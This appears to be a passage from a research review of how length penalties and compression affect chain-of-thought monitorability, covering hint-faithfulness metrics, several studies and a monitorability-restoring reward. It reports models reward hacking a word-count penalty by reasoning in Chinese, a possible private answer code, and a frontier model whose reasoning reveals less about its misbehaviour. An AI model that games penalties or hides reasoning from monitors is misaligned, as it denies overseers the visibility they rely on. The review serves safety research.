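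By that count, a model is faithful if it writes that the professor favours option A but that it must think for itself, and then chooses A. In 2026, the two researchers classed such a response as unfaithful because the model denied relying on the hint. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning presented the hint as a basis for the answer.

The two counts can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, a hint changes 100 of a model's answers. Before training with a penalty, the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of them and openly relies on it in 20. After training, it mentions the hint in 45 and openly relies on it in 30. Faithfulness falls from 60% to 45% if we count mentions, but rises from 20% to 30% if we count open reliance.

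The researchers applied both methods to Arora and Zanette's own models. A keyword count reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model. When judged by whether they openly relied on the hint, the same models became more faithful as the penalty grew. The keyword count also depended heavily on where the hint appeared in the prompt. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to measure. Open reliance is better evidence of why the model chose its answer, but even a passing mention of the hint can alert a careful reader to a possible influence.

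Lewis-Lim and colleagues' monitor also checked for signs that the added sentence had influenced the answer, so the definition does not explain the losses they found on their medical questions. The amount of compression may partly explain them. The 2026 penalty never cut Qwen3-4B's output below about 15% of its original length, and the researchers couldn't shorten it much further without damaging the model's abilities. The 512-token target cut the reasoning of a newer version of Qwen3-4B to about 8% of its original length on MATH-500. The relative reward cut it to 16%, and none of the models trained with that reward had the large losses seen with the shortest target.

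### Other penalties and a partial repair

Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two other studies of length penalties, which had different results. In 2025, Matt MacDermott and colleagues found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. In 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks with a penalty on reasoning longer than a fixed length.

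MacDermott's models avoided the word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese text has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by spaces may treat a whole sentence as one word. This is reward hacking, since the model lowers its word count without doing less reasoning. A monitor that reads Chinese could still follow the reasoning, but a person who doesn't read it could not. Penalising tokens instead of words would remove most of this advantage.

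In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tried to restore the monitorability that reasoning loses when it is compressed. They first trained GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, for 200 steps with a length penalty that applied only to correct answers. Another language model then gave each chain of thought two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer and one for whether a person could understand it. The monitorability score was the geometric mean of the two ratings.

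They then trained the compressed model to write reasoning that was more informative about its output. For each question, the model produced several pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for pair i was

(1/|o_i|) · [log π(o_i|x, z_i) − log(average of π(o_i|x, z_k) over all k)]

where |o_i| is the length of the output and π is the probability the model gives it. Suppose the output is a single token with a probability of 80% after its own chain of thought and 20% after each of three others. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output is equally likely after every chain of thought, the reward is zero.

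A model could increase this reward by inventing a private code, in which an odd phrase stands for a particular answer. To discourage that, the researchers penalized changes in which outputs followed a given chain of thought. They also concentrated the training on the least informative chains. The results with the looser of two limits on such changes were:

| Test | Score before compression | Score after compression | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
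|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, the second stage recovered over half of the loss and gave up a fifth of the savings. Some of the recovery may come from longer reasoning, because a longer chain of thought has room for more of the steps that count towards the score. The initial fall in the score is also weaker evidence of harm than a monitor's failure to notice a hint, because omitting routine algebra can lower the score without hiding anything a monitor needs.

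Anwar and colleagues measured the drop in score relative to the original model, so their experiment doesn't show how the same training without a length penalty would have changed the score. They measured the recovery by comparing the model before and after the second stage, so that result doesn't depend on the missing control.

### Length and monitorability in frontier models

OpenAI has committed not to put direct optimization pressure on the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The article gives shortening the chains of thought as an example of such pressure. A token limit on the whole response, or a penalty on its total length, would shorten the reasoning less directly, and developers may disagree about whether either counts as direct pressure.

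Guan and colleagues list length penalties among the reasons to expect monitorability to decline. They found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, but they varied length mainly through the reasoning effort setting, which changes how long an already trained model reasons. Their result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty, since a model trained to be brief might leave out different things from one set to a lower reasoning effort.

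Their results suggest that, instead of penalizing length, a developer can often replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller model at high effort. The smaller model can match the larger one's abilities and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run overall. The researchers call this extra cost a monitorability tax. Whether it is worth paying depends on how much the developer relies on reading the reasoning, since a length penalty saves money by cutting the tokens that a monitor reads.

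A later study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), also leaves the effect of length penalties open, because it examines only pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The researchers used two indirect measures of monitorability, which they describe as imperfect: how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. A model that is good at either could more easily keep its reasoning from a monitor.

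Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Their results mean that monitorability could fall from one generation of models to the next even if the developer never penalized length.

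*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning before it writes each token. Comparing Astra with an earlier model would therefore mix the effects of any pressure on length with those of architecture, pretraining and reinforcement learning.
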